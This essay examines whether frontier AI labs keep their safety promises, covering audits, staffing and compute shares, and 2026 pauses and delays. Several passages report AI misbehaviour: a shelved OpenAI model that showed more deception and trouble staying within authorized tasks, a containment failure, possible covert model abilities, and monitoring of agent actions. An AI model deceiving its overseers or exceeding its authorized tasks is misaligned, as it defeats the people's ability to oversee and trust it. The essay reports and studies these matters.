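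The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* were looser. The company described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do much less good if only one developer adopted them, and said its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar measures. OpenAI's clause requires a particular release by a competitor and a public announcement, whereas Google DeepMind's could apply just because other companies haven't acted.

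The reasoning behind both clauses is stronger for misuse than for misalignment. If a competitor already offers a model that will help anyone design a pathogen, a terrorist can use that one, and a second unguarded model adds little danger. But each model that might escape its developer's control adds a separate risk. If three such models each had an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 14%. A competitor's carelessness therefore gives a lab no reason to take less care in controlling its own systems.

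Clauses like these can also lower standards across the industry even if no company makes a large cut. One developer relaxes a safeguard, a second relaxes its own to a level just above the first's, and the first can then treat the new level as normal. NASA's engineers raised the limit on acceptable O-ring damage in much the same way, by comparing each flight with the last. OpenAI's duty to announce any adjustment would at least let outsiders see this happening.

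### Audits of many promises

These cases are well known because something went wrong or changed, so they may make the labs look less reliable than they are. Audits that score every promise in a set avoid this problem, but their results depend on what the auditors can see.

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as security testing and protecting their models from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored sixteen companies on public evidence that they had kept them. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was just over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average there was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. But a zero means only that a company disclosed nothing that earned credit, so a company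 with excellent security could score zero if it kept its measures private, as companies often do to avoid helping thieves.

Published safety frameworks are easier to compare because the documents themselves are the evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) assessed twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure what companies promised, not whether they did it. Anthropic's score predates version 3.0 of its framework.

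A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The room for improvement was greatest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them:

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best practice of any company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
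| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" instead of setting a measurable limit. Many promised only that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, and nobody can show that a company broke such a promise.

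Stelling and colleagues grant that low scores may be natural in a young field. Their standard comes from industries that have had decades to learn from accidents, and labs can't adopt methods for analyzing AI risk that don't exist yet. The field's youth is a weaker excuse for low governance scores, since other industries worked out long ago how to appoint a risk officer and hire auditors.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their promises. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. It also surveyed the companies about practices that outsiders can't easily see, such as whistleblower protections and external model testing. Seven reviewers then gave each company a letter grade in each area, and the institute averaged the grades.

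Anthropic had the highest overall grade and led in five areas, while OpenAI led in risk assessment. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above C− for existential safety, which covers plans for preventing the largest-scale AI catastrophes. The panel wanted Anthropic and Google DeepMind to restore their commitments to pause, and OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding its internal safety advisers.

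The index depends more on judgment than the other audits do. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed. One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the text of Anthropic's policy, which allows the company to proceed in a dangerous race but doesn't commit it to doing so. Companies could answer the survey, but they chose what to tell the reviewers.

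### What a reviewer with access found

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has seen more of Anthropic than any of these graders. It is not a complete outsider, since it advised Anthropic on the first Responsible Scaling Policy under its earlier name, ARC Evals. In October 2026, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but it removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

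Reviewers of Anthropic's risk report thought the company was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

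This last finding is some of the best evidence of decoupling at a lab, because it compares what outsiders could see with what they couldn't. But it covers one company and one kind of safeguard, and it comes from a review that METR considered lightweight. Anthropic allowed the criticism to be published, and its *Risk Report* (2026) names some of the same weaknesses, including the possibility that models have stronger covert abilities than the company believes.

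METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about the automation of research, where a model might speed up dangerous technologies, including AI itself. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. For the August report, Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but doubted Anthropic's judgment about its early warning threshold, which it found the models had plausibly already crossed.

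Access improved further in October 2026, when Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). This brings METR closer to the position of the inspectors who test an aircraft carrier's crew, although Anthropic can presumably end the arrangement, which a carrier's captain can't do.

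### Are cheap, visible promises kept more often?

If labs make promises mainly for their reputation, we would expect them to keep the ones that are cheap and easy to check, and drop the ones that are costly or hard to check. The published record allows a rough test of this, though the cost ratings here are estimates because neither company has disclosed what each promise cost.

| Promise | Cost | Can outsiders check it? | What happened |
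|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: appoint an officer responsible for the policy | Low | Yes | Kept |
| Anthropic: publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Low | Yes | Kept so far |
| Anthropic: launch ambitious security research projects | Moderate | Partly | Launched by April 2026 |
| Anthropic: test models every three months | Moderate | Partly | Three days late in 2024, then changed to six months |
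| Anthropic: define tests for the fourth safety level before training a third-level model | Moderate | Yes | Dropped in March 2025 |
| Anthropic: put third-level safeguards in place | Substantial | Partly | In force since May 2025, with lapses |
| OpenAI: give 20% of its 2023 compute to alignment | High | No | Far short, according to staff |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards aren't ready | Very high | Yes | Withdrawn in February 2026 |

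The pattern broadly fits the prediction about how demanding a promise is, since the companies kept both of the least demanding promises and neither of the two most demanding ones. Whether outsiders could check a promise seems to have mattered less, and it may affect how a company abandons a demanding promise more than whether it does. Everyone would have noticed if Anthropic had kept training a model that its own policy required it to pause, so it had to withdraw the promise openly. OpenAI never had to withdraw its pledge, since nobody outside the company could measure whether it was kept.

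Eight promises are far too few to prove this, and seven come from Anthropic, which has published the most about its own conduct. The audits can't settle it either. Wang and colleagues could credit companies only for what they disclosed, so promises about visible work were bound to score better than promises about hidden work. Stelling and colleagues' results count against a simple signalling explanation, because a lab that cared only about its image should have adopted the cheap governance measures that would raise its score, and most labs had not. Those measures may be more expensive than they look, because an independent risk officer can block a profitable launch.

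The third-level safeguards are the best counterexample, because they required real work and Anthropic did it. To meet the standard, it built classifiers, programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with forcing it to develop the classifiers and says the cost to the company was reasonable. The policy gave safety staff a written requirement to point to when their work competed with launches, and a sincere but imperfect policy can change practice in this way.

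Anthropic still adjusted its promise as the deadline arrived. In May 2025, the month it activated the safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee bent on theft, arguing that the dangers in question did not depend on such thefts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* then disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that the company had not noticed earlier. The gap was a failure of competence rather than sincerity, but it shows how far practice can drift from a promise even when everyone at the company believes it is being kept. The promise to publish reports was easier to keep, and it proved valuable because the public learned of the gap through them.

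Anthropic has sometimes changed its practice to fit its policy and sometimes changed the policy instead. It improved its safeguards to reach the third level. But when it reviewed its first year under the policy, in 2024, it found four small lapses, including the late round of tests, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules as well as better tracking. Anthropic said that the lapses posed minimal risk and that a longer interval would produce better tests than a rushed schedule. Both claims are plausible, and Anthropic's decision to publish the lapses suggests that it wasn't trying to hide them.

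### When a promise's assumptions fail

Anthropic defends version 3.0 by arguing that a promise should change when the assumptions behind it turn out to be wrong. It had expected danger thresholds to be clear, but they weren't. Its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the danger became obvious, but they moved slowly. It also concluded that the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company, citing a RAND report's statement that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

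The unclear thresholds are a good reason to rewrite a policy that depended on them. The other reasons are weaker because the 2023 policy had already addressed them. Anthropic wrote then that meeting the higher levels might take research breakthroughs, and it promised to pause if it couldn't build the required safeguards in time. It also refused to accept careless competitors' models as an excuse. The main change was in Anthropic's opinion of whether pausing would do any good if its competitors didn't pause too.

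That opinion may be correct. Economic models differ on how much one lab can achieve by stopping, and restraint can do harm if the company that takes over is more dangerous. Williams and Freund accept that the collective problem is real. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest change to a promise the company would not keep. They also say the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. Participants in experiments similarly avoided learning how their choices affected a stranger.

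In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, also thinks it shows more integrity to drop a commitment officially than to break it silently later. But he describes what remains as a decision to release models whenever Anthropic finds its own arguments reasonable. The weaker promise offers less protection than the stronger one did, even if Anthropic is honest about the change.

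A promise gives outsiders assurance only if it binds the company even when the company would rather break it. A lab with a long lead has room to be careful anyway, and a lab whose competitors are all careful loses little by joining them. A policy that requires restraint in those two cases, but not in a close race, mostly commits the lab to what it might have done without a policy. Williams and Freund note that a pause would have been a credible signal of serious danger and might have pushed others to act. If a lab instead used a Risk Report to call the danger unacceptable and justify going ahead, it would not have the same effect.

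Conditional promises can still help labs coordinate. If every lab is willing to stop when the others do, and each can verify what the others are doing, the promises could lead to a pause. But if every lab waits for strong evidence that its competitors have already become safe, none ever has to act. Players in the collective-risk game faced the same difficulty when each expected the others to withhold contributions.

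Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on anyone else. Williams and Freund suggest committing to a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals, or requiring board approval to release any model above a certain capability. Both would be far less burdensome than a pause. Anthropic has since moved somewhat in this direction. In April 2026, version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the choice of reviewers.

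The law can also make a promise binding. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A fine of that size would hardly matter to a company that stood to lose billions of dollars by delaying a model, and the risk of being fined gives lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague.

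A company can also do more than it has promised. In version 3.1 of its safety policy, Anthropic clarified that it can pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, and later in 2026 it delayed training a new model. But it could have paused without any policy, so the clause gave outsiders no reason to expect the delay.

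## How much staff, computing power and research goes to safety

Frontier labs publish their safety promises but disclose little about how much staff and computing power they devote to safety. Outsiders have only a few measurements, and few of them cover the same kind of work.

### Counting people

Olson made the broadest staff count in March 2026. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she found roughly 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. She called this a rough estimate. Mentat points out that the count doesn't define a safety job, which could mean alignment research, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), trust and safety, or policy. Only some of these jobs have much to do with catastrophe.

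Individual companies also differ widely from the average. Mentat cites reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If Olson's 373 includes those people, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 between them, but Mentat's and Olson's figures may come from separate counts.

The figure for OpenAI has some support from the spring 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) gives an account of the teams' work from Zico Kolter, the board member who chairs OpenAI's safety committee. One team builds guardrails and runs evaluations, another applies the company's Preparedness Framework, and others train models to follow human values, write the specification for how models should behave, or carry out investigations. Much of this work concerns the everyday behavior of a chatbot, so probably far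 fewer than 200 people work mainly on catastrophic risk.

OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), which would put safety staff at 4.4% of the total. The company planned to reach 8,000 employees by the end of the year. Keeping the share at 4.4% would take about 156 more safety staff, and with no safety hires it would fall to 2.5%. But hiring more salespeople doesn't obviously increase the number of safety staff needed to prevent a catastrophe, so safety staff as a share of researchers would be a better measure. That share would be higher.

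Most of the dilution probably comes from sales. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, classified the labs' openings in early March. Sales and related jobs made up 31% of Anthropic's openings, up from 17% a year earlier, and 28% of OpenAI's, up from 18%. Research made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

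Denain and Hutcheson don't report safety jobs separately, so their research figures are an upper limit on openings for safety researchers, though other safety jobs may be listed under engineering or policy. The two also report that OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its list, which implies around 700 openings. OpenAI was therefore advertising about 50 research jobs and nearly 200 sales jobs, and the sales figure is roughly the number of people it had working on safety. One posting can lead to ten hires or none, so this comparison is better evidence of where the company was growing than of how many people it would end up with.

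Changes over time are even harder to track. In August 2024, a former researcher said that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). That loss can't be compared directly with the 2026 figure of 200 people, which includes many kinds of safety work that the earlier figure left out. Kolter said that other teams had taken over some of the research of two groups OpenAI had dissolved, one of them Superalignment.

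In July 2026, OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. The merger could make safety part of every researcher's job, or it could leave safety staff with less protection when a launch is near. If a separate safety team still exists, its headcount would be the same in either case.

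Staff counts are also becoming less informative because AI now does much of the research. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's model Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means the model completes most of a task from general instructions while people supervise. Ten safety researchers with plenty of chips to run AI agents may now get more done than fifty without them, so a lab can expand or cut its safety work by changing how many chips it gets, without hiring or firing anyone.

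### Counting chips

Anthropic's estimate that safety work used 6% of its research compute, published on 17 September 2026, is the best measurement of a lab's safety effort so far. It covers only 13 to 20 July and excludes compute used to serve customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes the figure as a snapshot. The safety share would have been unusually low if a large training run started that week, and it might have been unusually high if the company was testing a model before release.

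Anthropic also decided for itself which work to count as safety. It says it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations to monitor key metrics such as this one.

The company fairly cautions that safety research needs less compute than training. A team could spend months designing a test for deception and use hardly any chips, while a colleague's training run used thousands. A lab with a tenth of its researchers on safety might therefore use only 2% or 3% of its compute for safety. But this doesn't justify every low share, because some safety research needs a great deal of compute. OpenAI's Superalignment team asked for more compute and didn't get it, despite the company's pledge of 20%.

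The 6% is a substantial amount of money. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If all of it had gone to research and development, and the July week was typical, safety's share would have been just under $600 million. The true amount must be smaller, because some of the spending was on chips that served customers. In the first half of the year, at least 73% of the company's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If research took 73% of the third-quarter total, safety's share was about $440 million.

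The $600 million is an upper bound on safety compute. It excludes salaries and any safety work that Anthropic doesn't classify as research.

### Counting papers

Publications are easy to count, but they are an unreliable guide to how much effort goes to safety. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Finke used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else, then fitted a curve for each company to see how the safety share had changed.

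Safety's share of published research was rising at OpenAI and, more slowly, at Google DeepMind. It was falling at Anthropic, which was the clearest trend of the three. Finke concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dates from around 2023, but also suggests that the share may have fallen only because the people who build Anthropic's products have started to publish more.

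Readers of the post found further problems with the count. It missed many of Anthropic's safety papers, which appear only on a separate alignment website, and this may explain some or all of the decline. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of work on biology and other sciences, which makes safety look like a smaller part of its AI research than it is.

The most serious objection to measuring safety effort by counting papers was that labs seldom publish research that would help a competitor build a better model, but are fairly willing to share safety research. Suppose a lab runs 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects, and publishes 8 of each. Half of its papers are about safety, but only a tenth of its projects are. If the lab then publishes just 2 of the capability projects, the safety share of its papers rises to 80%, even though its researchers are doing the same work.

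A lab's safety share can therefore rise just because the lab publishes less of its capability work, which may explain part of OpenAI's improvement. Finke acknowledges that it is doubtful whether the count measures what it is meant to. Weighting each paper by its number of authors might improve the count, but it would still miss work that labs don't publish.

### Work that the shares leave out

A count of safety researchers leaves out a lot of mitigation work done outside research teams. For example, security engineers who stop a foreign government from stealing a model lower the risk of catastrophe, and so do product engineers who limit what an AI agent can do without permission.

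Monitoring AI agents also takes computing power. In August 2026, IT之家 reports, Anthropic's systems checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents before the agents acted on them, and blocked about one in 47,000. Other systems reviewed what agents had already done and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a human reviewer. That may mean there are too few reviewers, but if the systems rank transcripts well, the 50 worst may be the only ones that need human review.

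*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of how a lab could report its compute so that less of this work goes uncounted. Larsen and Dean write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants labs to slow down. Their numbers are invented, but the categories are useful. The second column shows the same lab after it has moved most of its compute away from improving its models.

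| Use of compute | Before slowing | After slowing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer data used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Research that does little for capabilities, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Before any slowdown, safety research is about 6% of the research total in this example, almost the same as Anthropic's figure. Counting the classifiers in both safety research and the research total would raise the share to about 11%. A company could honestly report either figure, so a safety share means little unless the company also publishes its categories.

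Methods that improve both safety and the product cause a larger problem. Larsen and Dean would count any work that has even some effect on capabilities as capabilities work. That rule is sensible for limiting how fast models improve, but it undercounts mitigation. If a lab used 6% of its research compute for work that was only about safety and another 15% for work that served both purposes, its safety share would be 6% under their rule and 21% if all the work that served both purposes counted as safety.

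Westover and Sheffield point out that the simplest rule would class everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They reject it partly because labs should be able to use their remaining compute for safety. They also treat activities that need little compute as negligible, which is reasonable for a limit on compute. But some of these activities, such as writing a plan for containing a dangerous model, may still matter a lot for safety.

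A lab's safety share changes if it halts research, but not if it holds back a finished model. If a lab with a 6% safety share stopped half of its other research and left those chips idle, the share would rise to about 11% without any new safety projects.

### Where the proposed minimums come from

The best-known target comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), in which Yoshua Bengio and other prominent researchers urged major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. The share of computing power that Anthropic devotes to safety would have to rise more than fivefold to reach a third. The comparison is inexact because the target applies to whole research and development budgets and includes work on ethical problems well short of catastrophe.

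Bengio and his co-authors argue for spending a third on safety because it has many unsolved problems and, in their view, deserves funding on a scale comparable to capabilities. They did not estimate how much safer the world would be at a third than at a fifth or a half. Their number is an informed judgment about priorities, so a lab that spends 20% has not fallen short of an evidence-based threshold.

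Proposals from 2026 would set minimum shares for a different purpose, to slow the development of more capable models. As Gan summarizes it, the AI Futures Project would require labs to give minimum shares of compute to customers and to safety research that outsiders can inspect. Labs couldn't then use that compute to build more capable models. The group published its first ideas in August in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), after less than a week of brainstorming, and didn't present any of them as polished.

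In Larsen and Dean's example from November, safety research rises from 4% to 11% of all compute, but its share of research compute rises from about 6% to more than a third because capability research shrinks so much. If capability research had stayed at 66% of all compute, the same increase in safety work would have brought that share only to about 14%. The lab therefore reaches Bengio's third mainly by cutting capability research.

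Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capability compute at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and that a lab could meet the cap and remain far too dangerous. Larsen and Dean want governments to use the year to agree on something more lasting. They say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any given detail.

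Gan's model is the only one of these measures that links the share devoted to safety to its effect on risk, and that link depends on the assumption that safety research is productive. Gan also tests what happens if a regulator must fix a constant share before anyone knows how productive the research is. Committing early does little harm unless safety work also advances capabilities. This is a good argument for setting some minimum now, before researchers agree. But the exception weakens that argument, because many of the safety methods labs like best also improve their products.

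Any minimum would need checking. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that labs regularly report how they divide their compute and that outside auditors verify the reports. The longer version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how this could work. A company would log every job on its chips, with the owner and the hours used, and classify each job as capabilities or other work. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not classified as capabilities.

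Dean and Larsen think that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's compute, audits could confirm that capability research had dropped from 66% to 20%, but not that safety research had risen from 4% to 6%.

### Whether the share is too small

A firm that spends only 3% of its resources on safety isn't necessarily underinvesting, because it may have run out of good safety projects. One that spends 30% could still be underinvesting if it is turning down excellent projects.

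Doubling Anthropic's safety compute would cost another $600 million a quarter, or $2.4 billion a year. Under the valuation that Jones uses, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth about $3.4 billion to the US population alone, so the extra compute would be worth buying if it reduced the risk by even that much. If the owners of a $1 trillion company counted only the value of their shares, they would need a reduction of about one in 400 to break even.

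Someone who puts the risk at 10% or 25% would find it hard to argue that doubling a leading lab's safety compute would reduce that risk by less than one in a million. For anyone with those estimates, 6% therefore looks too low when judged by society's interests, though it may be about right, or even generous, when judged by the owners'. The real cost is higher than $2.4 billion if the chips have to come from capability research and a competitor pulls ahead, but it would have to be more than a thousand times higher to equal the value to society of a one-in-a-thousand reduction in risk.

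The calculation assumes that someone can use the compute well. About 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, according to a rough count based mostly on the staff of known organizations, and that number had been growing by about 21% a year. If OpenAI's safety staff grew at that rate while the company expanded to 8,000 people, their share would fall from 4.4% to 3%. To keep the share higher, OpenAI would have to train new safety researchers or hire them from other organizations, and hiring them from elsewhere would not increase the total.

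A shortage of safety researchers is a weaker excuse for a frontier lab than for almost anyone else. The labs already employ many of the world's best machine-learning researchers and could reassign some of them to safety. Those researchers would need time to learn the field, but their experience would help. And if AI agents can lead a quarter of Anthropic's research, they can presumably do some of its safety research too, though people would have to check their work because the models' own alignment is uncertain.

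One reader of Finke's post objected more radically that none of the labs' safety research could prevent human extinction, and that the world would be slightly safer without their safety teams because the labs would then be easier to shut down. On that view, the whole 6% is wasted and only delay counts as mitigation. Few people inside the labs would go that far, but those who doubt that current methods can align a superintelligence should give more weight to delay than to how much the labs devote to safety.

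### Whether effort follows belief

If labs acted on their leaders' stated risk estimates, the labs whose leaders see more danger would do more to reduce it. Under Jones's formula, doubling the perceived risk should double the desired ratio of mitigation to consumption, all else equal. The available measures for the four labs show no such pattern.

| Lab | What its leader has said | What the counts show |
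|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% chance of things going very badly | 6% of research compute on safety; research 12% of openings; safety share of posts falling |
| OpenAI | "lights out for all of us" as the worst case | About 200 safety staff; research 7% of openings; safety share of posts rising |
| Google DeepMind | Risk probably "non-negligible" | Safety share of papers rising slightly |
| xAI | 10% or 20% chance that AI ends humanity | Two or three safety staff, reportedly |

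The mismatch is most striking at xAI. Musk's estimate of the risk is close to Amodei's, and in April 2026 he portrayed himself in court as a leading advocate of AI safety, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Yet xAI reportedly had a safety team of only a few people. Denain and Hutcheson found that in March it was advertising 27 jobs connected with preparing human data for training, so it had money to hire.

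The number for xAI comes from second-hand reports, and some of its engineers may do safety work without the title. But competition can't explain the difference between two or three people and 200, because OpenAI and xAI compete in the same market. Musk's testimony is weak evidence of what he believes, because it helped his lawsuit. However, he began warning about AI long before the case, and if he meant those warnings, the size of xAI's safety team is harder to explain.

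The measures conflict for the other three companies. Anthropic advertises relatively more research jobs than OpenAI, which fits its greater stated concern, but those jobs include capability research. The safety share of Anthropic's publications fell, while Amodei's risk estimate stayed at the top of the range he gave in 2023. OpenAI's share rose, but this may only be because it became more secretive about its other work. With four companies and no measure that covers all of them, even a strong link between belief and safety effort could go undetected.

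Safety effort can also grow while its share of resources falls. If a lab's research compute doubles in a year and the safety share drops from 8% to 6%, safety compute still grows by half. That may be enough if the problems stay the same size, but not if each new generation of models is harder to control than the last, as the labs' own staff expect.

Repeating Anthropic's measurement would be a much better test than comparing labs. The company raised its rating of misalignment risk in August 2026, a few weeks after the July measurement. If the safety share in a comparable week later that year were no higher, and the company had not slowed down or strengthened its monitoring since, it would be hard to say that the new rating had changed how Anthropic used its chips.

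## Pauses, delayed releases and other costly steps in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each took steps that lost them time, sales or computing power. These steps are the best evidence against the idea that the labs know about a danger and neglect it.

| Step | When | What came before it | Length | What the company gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | February | A government demand | Still in dispute in October | A defense contract, and possibly other customers |
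| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | April | Its own findings about the model's hacking ability | About two months | General sales of its best model |
| OpenAI pauses some training | August | A security incident and a worrying test result | Two weeks, longer for its largest run | Training time |
| OpenAI adds monitoring | August | The same two events | Continuing | About 20% more compute for the work it covers |
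| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation | 20 September to 1 October | A containment failure | 11 days | Work on its most capable models |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | Poor results in alignment tests | Until a successor came out in November | A launch planned for October |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Announced 30 November | Misuse filters that needed improvement | Until the filters improve | Some launches |
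| Anthropic delays its next pretraining run | Announced 30 November | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | Part of its lead |

The companies made all eight decisions themselves. Anthropic also lost sales in June, when the US government took its best models off the market for twenty days, according to *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026). That loss isn't evidence of what Anthropic believes, because the company didn't choose it.

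### OpenAI's pauses and monitoring

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the newest models it planned to release. It spent two weeks attacking and strengthening its own research systems, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Smaller training jobs continued, but the largest planned run was still on hold as of the announcement. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also shifted resources toward safety.

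OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to a July security incident involving models under test and to early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework. That framework requires safeguards during the development of any model at that level, so OpenAI was partly keeping a promise when doing so was expensive.

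The new monitoring covers OpenAI's riskiest work and adds about 20% to the compute cost of that work. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring. The added 20% is not a share of the company's total compute, and it is separate from the 20% of compute that OpenAI promised to alignment in 2023. If the monitored work used a quarter of OpenAI's research compute, the monitoring would add 5% to the research total. That would still be a large commitment, close to the 6% that Anthropic measured for all its safety work in one week of July.

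The second pause was broader, because OpenAI stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models. It ran from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that pausing hurt its competitive position.

During that pause, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, cited a Wall Street Journal report of more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning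 run. OpenAI said it was still working toward a full safety case, meaning a rigorous argument from evidence.

### Anthropic's restricted model and the Pentagon

Because of Mythos Preview's hacking ability, Anthropic released it in April only to selected organizations, which used it to secure their software. On 9 June, the company put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The restriction therefore delayed wider sales by about two months. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. So Anthropic had reason for caution, even if the model was less of an advance than its reputation suggested.

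When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands, it put more business at risk than the contract, which was worth up to $200 million. The supply-chain risk designation that followed could also drive away other customers. The refusal shows that Anthropic will give up money for a principle. But the dispute was over surveillance and autonomous weapons, so it doesn't show that the company spends enough to prevent a loss of control over AI.

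### How much a six-week delay achieves

Anthropic delayed the start of its next pretraining run from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Amodei saying the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He also said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. The delay doesn't affect models already on sale, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

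Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up nearly half of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers build and test their models. He therefore favors slowing down over stopping, which he thinks would be infeasible and would deny people AI's benefits. But he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

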